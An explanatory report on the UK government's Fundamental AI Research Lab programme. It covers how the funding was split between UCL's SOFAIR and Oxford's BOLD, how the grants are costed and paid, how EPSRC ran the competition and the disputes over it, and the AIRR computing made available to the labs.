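# The UK's £40 million Fundamental AI Research Lab

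## What did the government announce in March 2026, and what followed?

The Fundamental AI Research Lab is a UK government programme that pays university researchers to look for new ways of building artificial intelligence (AI). The government announced it on 4 March 2026 as a single lab with up to £40 million over six years. On 23 June it named two labs and raised the total to up to £60 million. University College London (UCL) leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, or SOFAIR. The University of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, or BOLD. Both labs also get free computing time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded supercomputers for AI.

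### The March announcement

The UK government offered up to £40 million in funding, and access to the AIRR "worth tens of millions of pounds", in its 4 March press release, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. The lab did not yet have a director, staff or a host university, and the announcement was partly an invitation to researchers to compete to run it.

The government described the work as "blue sky" research, meaning research that starts from a scientific question rather than a product and may well fail. It said such research might fix problems such as hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning. It also mentioned earlier medical diagnoses, more resilient infrastructure and faster scientific discovery. These are hopes for where the research could eventually lead, and the government set no targets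 or dates for them.

In the call for bids, UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the funders set no research priorities beyond a focus on "novel fundamental AI development", so applicants did not have to address the faults on the government's list. But they required the lab to rethink how AI systems work instead of enlarging existing ones.

### Models, training and scaling

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the training software has the model predict the next word or part of a word in a passage of text and measures how far off the prediction was. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further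 to answer questions and carry out tasks rather than just continue a text.

Scaling means improving AI by training larger models on more data with more computing power. It has driven much of the field's recent progress, but it is expensive because larger models need more computation for each piece of text and developers also train them on more text. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. The term "frontier labs" often refers to the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

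Some developers publish a trained model's weights, known as open weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service and on its terms. The British labs intend to publish theirs. BOLD will release model weights, training software and test data, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026), and SOFAIR's director, David Barber of UCL, has promised open-source models.

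### "Fundamental" and "frontier"

Some outlets gave the project a different name. BOL News presented it as an attempt to rely less on Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in *UK unveils £40M frontier AI lab to strengthen tech independence*. BTW Media said the lab would focus on frontier systems in *UK government launches £40m frontier AI laboratory to accelerate advanced research*. Capacity used the official name in its story but not in its headline, *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026).

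The government used the word "frontier" once in its press release, to describe Raia Hadsell's job at Google DeepMind, not the lab. Hadsell chaired the panel that would judge the bids. But the government was partly responsible for the confusion, because a reader could easily take its language for a plan to catch up with OpenAI. The headline put Britain "in the fast lane", and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making sure that the next big breakthroughs happen in Britain.

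In its competition for the lab, UKRI asked for research that commercial AI labs are not pursuing because it is too early-stage or too risky, and told applicants not to duplicate what industrial frontier labs emphasise. It excluded applicants based solely in industry. Every bidding group had to include an organisation that can award degrees, and the winner had to train at least ten doctoral students. One aim of the call was for the new lab to help attract inward investment from frontier labs.

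It would be fairer to judge the two labs by whether they have found methods that other people, including the large companies, choose to use, although that is harder to measure and will take longer to show than whether they have produced a rival to ChatGPT by 2032. Nobody commissioned such a rival, so not having one by then would not be a failure on the programme's own terms.

### Who is responsible for what

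The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of science and AI policy, announced the lab in March 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that distributes most UK government research funding. It has a budget of over £9 billion and works through nine councils, most of which cover a group of academic disciplines. The relevant council is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose field includes computer science and mathematics.

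EPSRC did most of the practical work. It wrote the call, assembled the panel, kept the final decision on funding and pays the grants. In UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026), a routine check on the competition's fairness, EPSRC's AI team described its task as delivering the funding "at pace in collaboration with DSIT". DSIT handled policy and oversight. The call required the winner to meet EPSRC and DSIT at least monthly while setting up, and later to convene an advisory board that included DSIT every quarter.

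Andy Burnham later scrapped DSIT, on his first day as prime minister, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). Rishi Sunak had created it a little over three years earlier. According to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The business ministry took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Narayan kept the AI brief, was promoted to Minister of State for AI, and now works from both departments, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. BIST seems most likely to take DSIT's place at the labs' meetings, since it holds the science brief.

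Heloise Dunlop calls the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government. Dunlop argues that DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital work, whereas the AI minister now has to work across two departments with wider concerns. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, told Times Higher Education to expect "a period of policy flux" and months lost to reorganisation. The former science ministers Greg Clark and George Freeman welcomed the move, arguing that research belongs close to business and industrial policy.

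The direct effect on the two labs is probably small, because EPSRC holds their grants and the fact sheet lists no change to UKRI or EPSRC. The labs are more exposed to changes in the wider AI budget that funds them.

### The UKRI AI Strategy

That budget belongs to UKRI's first AI strategy, published on 19 February 2026, less than a fortnight before the lab announcement. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years from 2026 to 2030, more than to any other single area. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the total includes work that UKRI was to carry out on DSIT's behalf, and the government warned that this part could change as plans settled. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) had reported a slightly lower figure two months earlier, with AI spending rising to almost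 £400 million a year by 2030. The £1.6 billion averages £400 million a year, and the DSIT work may account for the difference.

UKRI divides its plans into six areas:

- developing AI technology and the science beneath it
- using AI in other fields of research
- training people
- helping companies and public services to adopt AI
- making AI responsible and trustworthy
- building data and computing infrastructure

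The labs fit best under the first heading, where UKRI promises large investment in the mathematics, computer science and engineering behind new AI systems. UKRI also names the kinds of AI in which it wants Britain to lead by 2031. These include explainable AI, whose reasons a person can inspect; edge computing, which runs on a local device rather than in a distant data centre; and human-in-the-loop systems, where a person steers or checks the work. SOFAIR's plan for AI that runs on widely available hardware and BOLD's plan for AI that works alongside people both fit that list well, although EPSRC had let the bidders choose their topics.

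UKRI named three investments when it launched the strategy. Up to £137 million goes to AI-assisted scientific discovery, starting with new drugs and treatments. Up to £250 million buys more cloud computing for the AIRR, and £36 million upgrades Dawn, a supercomputer at the University of Cambridge. The government had already announced all three between July 2025 and January 2026, and UKRI describes the labs as the first major investment under the strategy. This gives the labs more prominence than their size alone would. Even at £60 million, they account for less than 4% of the £1.6 billion, and their money has to last six years rather than the strategy's four.

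In August 2026, EPSRC followed with a £12.05 million competition for smaller awards, which will fund speculative, high-risk research on explainable AI, according to UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Each project can receive up to £602,500, so the fund would cover twenty projects if each received the full amount. EPSRC is therefore backing fundamental AI research through both two large university consortia and a set of small projects, for which it particularly welcomes early and mid-career researchers.

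### The sequence of events

The programme moved quickly for public research funding. Universities had about four weeks between the opening of the call and the deadline. The main dates in 2026, some of them taken from the timetable in the call, are these:

- **2 March:** EPSRC opens the competition, according to UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026), the form on which universities had to register their interest.
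- **4 March:** The government announces the lab.
- **16 March:** Registration closes. A university that has not completed the form cannot bid.
- **31 March:** Bids are due.
- **16 and 17 April:** The expert panel interviews applicants.
- **1 May:** Planned start of the grants.
- **23 June:** Ministers announce SOFAIR and BOLD in the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*.
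- **Soon afterwards:** BOLD holds a launch festival in Oxford for more than 350 researchers, innovators and policymakers, which the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches* describes.
- **July:** The new prime minister abolishes DSIT.
- **Autumn:** Both labs face the review that decides whether they receive the rest of their money.

The call was for a single award, with a start date of 1 May. The government named the two winners more than seven weeks after that date. The labs therefore have less time to prepare for the review than originally planned, unless EPSRC has also moved the later dates.

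Each lab begins with about £8 million, and UKRI said in June that it would release further funding after an assessment in autumn 2026, which EPSRC calls a stage gate. No result appears to be public as of early December. That is not in itself a bad sign, because under the March call confirmation of the outcome was expected only by the start of February 2027, with a five-year grant to follow from 1 May 2027. The £60 million is still a maximum, and most of it depends on the assessment.

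The government has meanwhile put new money into other parts of AI policy. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, includes £165 million for defences against biological threats and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, receives an additional £60 million, equal to the most that SOFAIR and BOLD could share over six years.

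## How is the money divided and paid?

EPSRC pays each lab's initial £8 million or so as two grants, one for research and one for doctoral students. A much larger research grant may follow after the autumn review. The headline totals of £40 million and £60 million include only what EPSRC would pay, and the universities have to cover the rest of the research costs.

### Full economic cost

The full economic cost (FEC) of a research project is its whole cost to the university. It includes direct expenses such as salaries and travel, and a share of the university's running costs. These running costs include offices, heating and security, as well as central services such as IT, personnel and the library, which UKRI's *How to include costs in your application* classes as indirect costs.

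Universities calculate these shared costs using a standard method, the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC). A university divides what it spends on buildings and central services for research by its number of full-time researchers. The result is a yearly charge for each full-time researcher on a project, as the University of Strathclyde's *Estates & indirect rates* sets out.

EPSRC normally pays 80% of a project's full economic cost. UKRI's *Costs you can apply for* requires the university to agree to find the other 20% elsewhere. A project with a full cost of £100,000 would therefore receive £80,000 from EPSRC.

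### The original £40 million

In the March call, UKRI offered a single lab up to three grants:

| Grant | Length | Full economic cost | EPSRC pays | Universities pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First research grant | 18 months | £7.5 million | £6 million | £1.5 million |
| Training grant | 6 years | £1.9 million | £1.9 million | – |
| Later research grant | 5 years | £40 million | £32 million | £8 million |
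| **Total** | | **£49.4 million** | **£39.9 million** | **£9.5 million** |

UKRI described the later grant in one place as up to £32 million and in another as up to £40 million "at 100% FEC". The £40 million must be the full economic cost (FEC) and the £32 million EPSRC's share, because £32 million is exactly 80% of £40 million. The lab's £40 million total also works out only if EPSRC pays £32 million for this grant, since £6 million, £1.9 million and £32 million make £39.9 million. The University of Cambridge's *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*, a notice to its own researchers, likewise described the whole award as up to £40 million at 80% of FEC.

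EPSRC planned for the research grants to overlap. The first would run from May 2026 to the end of October 2027, and the later one would start in May 2027. A successful lab would therefore have had six months to move staff from one grant to the other.

### What the universities must find

The universities' £9.5 million share did not all have to be new cash, because some of it would cover buildings and services they already run. They still have to pay for those, however, and the gap between funding and actual costs is often wider than 20%.

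Universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered 69.8% of the full cost of their research council work in 2024-25, according to *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator. At that rate, EPSRC's £38 million for research would have supported work costing about £54 million, leaving a gap of about £16 million. The rate is an average across many institutions, so the labs could recover more or less. The regulator's measure of full cost also includes a margin for long-term investment, so not all of the gap is money already spent.

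The training grant does not cover the full cost either. EPSRC pays up to 100% of its eligible costs, but academics cannot charge it for the time they spend supervising students, so their universities pay for that time. Across the sector, universities recovered 44.2% of the cost of training and supervising research students.

Some of the missing money also comes from the government, through the block funding for research that Research England, another part of UKRI, gives universities. Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* list £163.8 million for UCL and £174.2 million for Oxford. If the universities use this funding for their share, the programme costs the public more than its headline figure. Universities also subsidise research with fees from overseas students. The Office for Students found that teaching outside the publicly funded system, most of it for overseas students,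 made a surplus of £3.6 billion, while research ran a deficit of £5.5 billion.

### What changed in June

The first phase of the two labs takes about £16 million of the £60 million that UKRI announced in June. That leaves £44 million for later, or £22 million per lab if EPSRC splits it equally.

BOLD's share matches an equal split of the £60 million. The University of Oxford's *BOLD Fellow* (2026), a job advert, gives an initial investment of around £8 million and a possible further £22 million. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a notice for the same posts on the website of a European AI research network, also gives a total of up to £30 million. The remaining £30 million would go to SOFAIR, though this figure is inferred from BOLD's share.

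| EPSRC funding | March plan, one lab | June plan, each lab | June plan, both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, including students | £7.9 million | About £8 million | About £16 million |
| Later research grant | £32 million | About £22 million | About £44 million |
| **Maximum total** | **£39.9 million** | **About £30 million** | **About £60 million** |

The total budget grew by half while the number of labs doubled, so the maximum each lab can receive fell by a quarter. First-phase funding per lab stayed almost the same, and all of the reduction is in the later grant, which is 31% smaller per lab than in the March plan.

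This limits how much the labs can grow. The first research grant provides £4 million a year. Under the March plan, the later grant would have provided £6.4 million a year, an increase of 60%. It would now provide £4.4 million, an increase of 10%, which a few years of ordinary pay rises could use up. A lab that passes its review can therefore continue at roughly its present size, but it will need money from elsewhere to become much larger. Two labs also need two management teams, which leaves slightly less of the total for research.

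The universities' combined share also went up. If EPSRC still pays 80%, the £28 million of research funding per lab supports work with a full cost of £35 million, and the universities in each group must find the other £7 million. That makes £14 million across both labs, up from £9.5 million in March. Spread over six years, £7 million is a little over £1 million a year, less than 1% of the block funding that either UCL or Oxford receives. The host universities can probably afford it, though they carry similar costs on their other research council grants.

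These figures are all either maximums or rounded. UKRI told applicants it would publish some details of the winning bid on Gateway to Research, its public database of grants, but neither lab seems to have an entry there yet.

### What the grants can buy

The first research grant is mainly for people. It can pay postdoctoral researchers (who have finished a PhD and usually work on fixed-term contracts), fellows, data scientists and research software engineers. It can also cover managers, travel, training and staff exchanges with companies or other universities. UKRI requires the lab to fund at least one post responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion.

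No single item of equipment on this grant can cost more than £25,000, including VAT, although UKRI normally lets researchers apply for more expensive items. A server for training large AI models usually costs several times this limit, so the labs cannot use the first grant to build their own computing cluster. They have to rely on the AIRR and on whatever companies offer them.

Under UKRI's general rules, grants do not pay for basic computers or for publishing journal articles and conference papers. They also do not pay for a contingency fund, so a lab that underestimates its costs has to cut something or find the money elsewhere. Grants can cover visa costs for overseas staff who spend at least half their contracted time on the project, but not for their families, which is awkward for a programme that hopes to attract leading researchers from abroad. EPSRC planned to add further conditions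 when it made the awards, so the labs' own terms may differ in places.

### How many researchers the first grant could employ

Advertised salaries allow a rough estimate. UCL's *Research Fellow in AI & Optimisation for Physical Systems* (2026) offered £46,261 to £54,019, so £50,000 is a reasonable assumption for a postdoctoral researcher or an engineer. Employer's pension and National Insurance contributions add roughly £14,000. Universities also charge varying amounts for buildings and central services. The range used here is £40,000 to £80,000 a year, which is an assumption rather than a published rate.

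On those figures, each person's full cost is £104,000 to £144,000 a year, or £156,000 to £216,000 over 18 months. The entire £7.5 million would employ 35 to 48 people for that period. If a quarter goes on managers, travel, senior academics' time and other expenses, the number falls to between 26 and 36.

That is well above UKRI's minimum of six full-time research posts to support the students. But it is far below the "more than 80 researchers" BOLD expects to bring together, according to the University of Oxford's *Senior Programme Manager* (2026). BOLD merges existing research groups, so other grants presumably pay for many of its members.

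BOLD is spending part of its first grant on senior staff. It advertised for up to 12 fellows at £65,336 to £84,663 a year. On the same assumptions, they would cost £1.5 million to £2.3 million for a year, or 20% to 30% of the grant. SOFAIR has advertised more junior posts. The University of Edinburgh's *Post-Doctoral Research Associates (PDRAs)* (2026) offered five at £41,064 to £48,822.

The contracts are short because the research funding is guaranteed only for a short period. BOLD's fellows have 12-month posts and Edinburgh's researchers have 14-month posts. BOLD's programme manager has a contract to 14 December 2027, which suggests that BOLD's 18-month grant began in mid-June 2026. The short contracts could make recruitment harder. BOLD's notice on the ELLIS website invites applications from people at frontier labs and from academics who already lead their own groups, and some of them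 would be giving up a secure job for one year's funding. BOLD is looking into extensions but has not promised any.

### The student budget

The doctoral students have more security, because their grant lasts six years. UKRI asked bidders to show that they could support the students even if the later research grant never came. A lab also cannot move money between its research and training grants, so it cannot cut the student budget to cover a research shortfall.

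Each studentship lasts four years. UKRI's minimum stipend, the student's living allowance, is £21,805 for 2026-27, and the minimum fee is £5,238. For ten students over four years, the costs at those rates are:

- **Stipends:** £872,200
- **Fees:** £209,520
- **Total:** £1,081,720, or about £1.08 million

Managing the training programme can cost up to another £350,000. That leaves about £470,000 of the £1.9 million, or roughly £11,700 per student per year, for research expenses, higher stipends or extra students. UKRI adds a separate allowance for future rises in fees and stipends. The £2 million per lab in the June announcement may include that allowance, or may just be £1.9 million rounded up.

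Students in London are likely to cost more. SOFAIR's students will be based mainly at UCL and receive an enhanced stipend, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. UCL pays a different group of funded doctoral students at least £23,466 a year. At that rate, stipends and fees for ten students would total about £1.15 million. Up to half of the students on the grant may come from overseas, but UKRI pays only the home fee, so the university or another funder has to cover any difference.

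Ntumba reports in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD, new £30 million UK AI* that BOLD plans to take 18 doctoral students in its first phase. Even at the minimum rates, their stipends and fees would come to £1.95 million over four years. That would leave only about £50,000 of the £2 million for research expenses and management, so BOLD almost certainly needs other money to support that many students. Iconic, which works on AI for entertainment, and the lender Lendable are among the companies already paying for student posts, according to the University of Oxford's account of the lab's launch festival.

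## How were the winning universities chosen?

EPSRC chose SOFAIR and BOLD through a competition that gave universities 29 days to bid. Applicants submitted a short written proposal, then an expert panel interviewed them and advised EPSRC on whom to fund.

### Who could bid

In principle, any UK research organisation that met EPSRC's usual eligibility rules could lead a bid. UKRI opened the competition to universities only, but dropped that restriction three days later.

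The lead organisation also needed a considerable record of world-leading research in fundamental AI, an AI strategy, a good training environment for students, evidence that it could win support from industry, and the ability to set up a large lab quickly. These conditions probably ruled out most of the country's universities before the panel read about their ideas. They are also an awkward fit for a programme meant to find approaches the mainstream has neglected, because researchers with unusual ideas do not always work in the departments with the strongest records.

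Each organisation could lead only one bid, and each researcher could appear on only one. A university could join other bids as a partner if different researchers took part. UCL and Oxford each lead one of the winning groups and belong to the other.

Companies could not be formal partners in the first round. Bidders could describe their existing links with industry, but UKRI deferred formal partnerships until the autumn stage gate.

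### From the survey to the interviews

UKRI used the registration survey, which closed on 16 March, to plan the panel's membership. Universities could withdraw after registering. Some applicants seem to have found the survey confusing. On Friday 13 March, one working day before it closed, UKRI added a note to the call explaining that a university's list of partners was not binding and that a university could bid alone.

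Large universities first had to decide internally what their one bid would be. At Cambridge, the AI programme ai@cam coordinated the application, according to *Coordinated call*, a notice from the university's data science centre, C2D3. Interested researchers had until 5pm on 11 March to email a brief note of their area of work. That was nine days after the competition opened and left ai@cam 20 days to choose a theme, assemble a team and write the bid. The notice gives no method for choosing between rival ideas. Cambridge is now a partner in SOFAIR, and it is not publicly known whether it also submitted its own bid.

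The full application was due on 31 March. UKRI set a limit for each part and gave the parts different weights:

| Part of the application | Limit | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and approach | 4 pages, plus a page for a workplan | Primary |
| Team capability | 2,000 words | Primary |
| Support from the host organisation | 1,000 words | Secondary major |
| Training environment | 1,000 words | Secondary major |
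| Work with partners and other stakeholders | 1,000 words | Secondary |
| Resources and costs | 1,000 words | Secondary |
| Ethics and responsible innovation | 500 words | Secondary |
| Doctoral students | 500 words, plus a costing spreadsheet | Secondary |

UKRI did not publish percentages for the weights, so it is hard to tell how much a poor answer on ethics, for example, could have hurt a strong scientific bid.

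In a four-page vision document, bidders had to describe their research and explain how they would build the lab in its first six months, run the 18-month grant, recruit staff, manage risks and use the AIRR. This left little room for scientific detail, so the panel must have relied heavily on the applicants' past work. EPSRC intended this. In its equality assessment, UKRI described the first round as a test of vision and of the ability to lead a large programme, with closer scrutiny of partnerships and responsible research to follow at the stage gate.

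UKRI scheduled the interviews for 16 and 17 April, just over two weeks after the deadline, with Easter in between. It expected four people from each bid: the academic lead, the training lead, a senior figure such as a pro-vice-chancellor, and one other. The panel would meet at Caxton House in London and interview them by video. Applicants could use generative AI to help prepare their bids, but panel members could not use it even to correct spelling.

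After the interviews, the panel would recommend which bid to fund. Quality was the main consideration, but in its final decision EPSRC could also take account of the "strategic context", a phrase it did not define.

### Raia Hadsell's role

The panel's chair, Raia Hadsell, has worked at Google DeepMind since 2014 and leads its frontier AI work as a vice president of research, according to the UK government. Hadsell was also one of three government AI ambassadors, with a brief to champion Britain's place "at the forefront of AI innovation and security" (UK government, 2025).

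It is unclear whether the ambassadors are paid. In December 2025, DSIT answered a parliamentary question about the pay and hours of everyone its ministers had appointed directly. The minister, Ian Murray, said the ambassadors would work two days a year until 21 November 2026 but gave no figure for their pay, as Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records. UK government rules allow such posts to be unpaid, or paid where there is a good reason. If the panel interviews counted towards the two days, they would have filled both.

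There was a good case for choosing someone with Hadsell's job as chair. A research director at a commercial lab is better placed than most academics to know what the companies have already tried, and so which ideas they are neglecting. An outside chair also avoids the conflict of interest that many British professors of AI would have, since their own universities might be bidding.

The job also gave Hadsell a potential conflict of interest. The chair of such a panel sees confidential research plans from groups that could later compete with DeepMind or supply it with ideas or staff. DeepMind would benefit if the panel preferred research that complements its own, and it is one of the frontier labs whose investment the programme is meant to attract. It also has an agreement with the government on AI opportunities and security, which the government was still in the early stages of carrying out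 in February, according to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026). There is no public evidence that any of this affected Hadsell's judgement or the result.

MPs objected to a comparable overlap when Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the government. Hadsell's position was less serious because it involved a single competition and EPSRC did not have to follow the panel's advice.

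There seems to be no public account of how UKRI handled Hadsell's interests. UKRI invited applicants to report conflicts by email so that it could consider them when choosing reviewers and panel members. People appointed directly by ministers declare their outside interests to their department in confidence. The UK government has published the terms of another such appointment, which require the appointee to withdraw from any matter in which they have a financial interest. It has apparently published nothing similar for Hadsell. UKRI did not name the other panel members when it announced the winners.

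EPSRC has general practices that could limit a chair's influence. *EDI in our business as usual work*, its summary of its equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI) measures, includes silent scoring at interviews, in which panel members normally record their scores before hearing anyone else's. EPSRC has not confirmed that this panel did so. It has promised to explain panel decisions more openly, but its new equality plan schedules that work for 2028 to 2029. Publishing the panel's membership and a list of who withdrew from which discussions would settle most of the concern sooner.

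### The dispute over the deadline

Kirsty Grainger, a former head of strategy at UKRI, criticised the short deadline in Times Higher Education's *UKRI's three-day research grant call 'unfair on applicants'* (2026). She was mainly criticising a competition for offshore wind grants that had been open for three working days, but the AI lab was another example. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Plans £40M State-Backed AI Research Lab to Challenge U.S. and China* says that Research Professional News, a trade publication, also reported criticism of the lab's timetable as "excessively compressed", but does not identify the critics.

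Times Higher Education compared the month that applicants had to apply for the AI lab with the eight weeks they could expect under EPSRC's equality plan. EPSRC makes the eight-week commitment in a summary of existing measures accompanying the plan, with exceptions for "an urgent business requirement" and for reasons outside its control. EPSRC therefore probably did not break its own rule, though it used the exception for one of its most prominent competitions of the year. UKRI allowed ten weeks for the much smaller awards on explainable AI that it offered in August.

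A UKRI spokesperson told Times Higher Education that eight weeks was its "standard position" but that external or strategic factors sometimes required a shorter period. In those cases, UKRI expects its staff to reduce the disadvantage to applicants, for example by announcing the competition early or asking for less.

EPSRC shortened the first application by moving part of the assessment to the stage gate. Bidders still had to write up to 7,000 words on top of the vision document, and their vice-chancellor or an equivalent had to approve the statement of support. EPSRC also announced the competition a week before it opened, but only to what it calls its "strategic framework" universities.

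EPSRC knew that the timetable would make it harder for some people to take part. In the equality assessment, which EPSRC's head of AI and robotics signed six days before the competition opened, UKRI noted that pregnancy, parental leave and caring responsibilities could keep researchers from applying, and that religious festivals fell within the period. It decided to go ahead "with caution" because the "required strategic timescales" meant it could not fully prevent these effects. UKRI added the assessment to the call only on 16 March, the day the survey closed, although EPSRC's stated practice is to publish such assessments alongside its funding calls.

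Grainger blames the government's budget cycle rather than UKRI's staff. Research councils often learn their budgets only shortly before the money becomes available, or even afterwards, and are reluctant to start new programmes until they do. They must also return any money they do not spend within the financial year. The first year's competitions therefore open in a rush.

This probably explains part of the hurry, since EPSRC could not tell universities about the lab until DSIT had confirmed the funding, but it does not explain the start date of 1 May. That was near the beginning of the financial year, so a lab that started in July would still have had nine months to spend that year's money.

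An eight-week competition would have closed on 27 April, four days before the planned start, so EPSRC could not have run one and kept to that start date. With hindsight, there was time for a longer competition, because ministers announced the winners 53 days after the planned start and eight weeks would have added only 27 days to the competition. But the decision to fund a second lab may have caused some of the delay, and EPSRC could not necessarily have foreseen that in February.

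### Did the short deadline favour large universities?

In a blog post, *Too Fast to Think*, Grainger argues that rushed competitions favour people who are already successful. Senior academics are more likely to have the time, staff and contacts to prepare a large bid within weeks. Teams that have worked together before can reuse their plans, while a new collaboration needs time to test its ideas. Grainger links this to the Matthew effect, the tendency of researchers who already have money and recognition to attract more of both. Grainger recommends a minimum application period of 12 weeks, without exceptions, and earlier public notice of likely competitions.

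At first sight, the results support this argument. Five universities fill all seven places in the two groups that UKRI announced:

| University | SOFAIR | BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| UCL | Leader | Partner |
| Oxford | Partner | Leader |
| Cambridge | Partner | – |
| Edinburgh | Partner | – |
| Imperial College London | – | Partner |

EPSRC's *Working with universities* lists all five among the 20 universities with the largest EPSRC portfolios. Edinburgh is the only one outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. UKRI asked bidders to show how they would work with people across the whole country, but EPSRC entered "n/a" under geographical location in the equality assessment.

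The results are weak evidence about the deadline, however, because large universities usually win most of EPSRC's money. EPSRC gives about 95% of its funding to 36 universities, which it calls its strategic partners. These are probably the same universities that received a week's notice of the lab, which gave them about a quarter more time than the four weeks of the competition. The requirement for a world-leading record in AI would have favoured the same few institutions however long the competition lasted. The panel could not give credit for extra money that a university offered to put in, a rule that worked slightly against the richest of these institutions.

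A better test would compare the universities that bid with those that considered bidding but dropped out. UKRI does not appear to have published even the number of bids, so nobody outside UKRI can calculate a success rate. It also planned to delete the survey answers in May, and these may have been the only full record of which universities registered but never applied.

The short deadline probably affected who took part within the winning universities more than which universities won. UCL and Oxford would have been strong candidates in a competition of any length. But a junior researcher at a large university, or one outside its established AI groups, had only days to hear about the bid and persuade colleagues to include an unfamiliar idea. That matters more for this programme than for most because it is meant to fund unfamiliar ideas.

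According to its equality plan, EPSRC plans to study between 2027 and 2029 why previous grant winners tend to do better when they apply again. The study would try to separate the quality of their applications from any advantage that comes from being established.

### Why did EPSRC fund two labs?

The only reason UKRI gave for funding two labs instead of one was the "significant opportunity identified through this programme". It did not say what the opportunity was, whether the panel had recommended both bids, or whether EPSRC or ministers had proposed the second award.

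The panel most likely funded two labs because it saw two strong bids with different aims. SOFAIR concentrates on the design of AI models and BOLD on how AI systems learn, so funding both spreads the risk in a field where many ideas fail. It also saved EPSRC from running another competition. But the labs are less independent than they look, since UCL and Oxford have researchers in both.

The change was also somewhat unfair to universities that did not bid. UKRI had advised organisations to apply only if they fully met its criteria, and some may have decided that competing for a single national award was not worth a month's work. If they had known there would be two awards, each with a smaller maximum, they might have judged their chances differently or proposed a narrower lab.

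## How much computing power comes with the award?

In the March call, EPSRC offered the winner 2 million GPU hours a year on the AIRR, the UK's public supercomputers for AI. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip used to train most AI models, and a GPU hour is one hour's use of one GPU. Each lab probably has the full 2 million hours, although only BOLD has published a figure. That is enough for thousands of small experiments a year, but a single training run for one of the most capable models may need more than thirty times as much.

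### The AIRR and its machines

The AIRR is open to researchers, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies. Its largest machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, a £225 million project that opened in July 2025. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people used it in its first year. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Each chip combines one GPU with a general-purpose processor.

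The AIRR's other site is the University of Cambridge. The first machine there, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to a UKRI notice on the jobs site Jobijoba. The £36 million upgrade to Dawn turned out to be a new machine with AMD chips, called Zenith, which Cambridge launched in June 2026. Zenith has roughly six times Dawn's performance, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), an account by a manager at Bristol's supercomputing centre. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* records that early users got access in August. In October, UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the AIRR's entry-level route.

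Cambridge did not reveal Zenith's precise specifications at the launch, according to BeBeez (2026), so its size is hard to compare with Isambard-AI's. AIRR users also share Zenith, because a second UKRI programme, the National Compute Resource, paid for part of it.

The AIRR is also starting to pay for commercial cloud computing. A pilot in July offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 worth per project, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026).

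The UK government wants public AI computing to grow from 21 exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030, a target it repeated in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The 21 exaflops figure matches Isambard-AI's theoretical maximum for very low-precision arithmetic, and real training runs achieve much less.

### Two supercomputers at £750 million each

The government has announced £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a separate £750 million for a new AIRR machine.

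The Edinburgh machine, the Next National Supercomputing Service, will succeed ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. It will serve academic and industrial research in general, according to *Next National Supercomputing Service*, a page by EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run it. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) includes up to £750 million for the machine and over £1 billion to expand the AIRR. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) reports that construction began in June 2026.

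The AIRR machine was part of the hardware plan that ministers launched the same month in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. It will combine established processors with newer, more specialised chips, and it did not yet have a site. In DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the ministry gave possible hosts until 10 August to come forward. It planned to divide the money as follows:

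- **£150 million:** new chips for inference, which means running models after training
- **£250 million:** other specialised hardware
- **£350 million:** conventional hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure

The first part should open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029-30 financial year.

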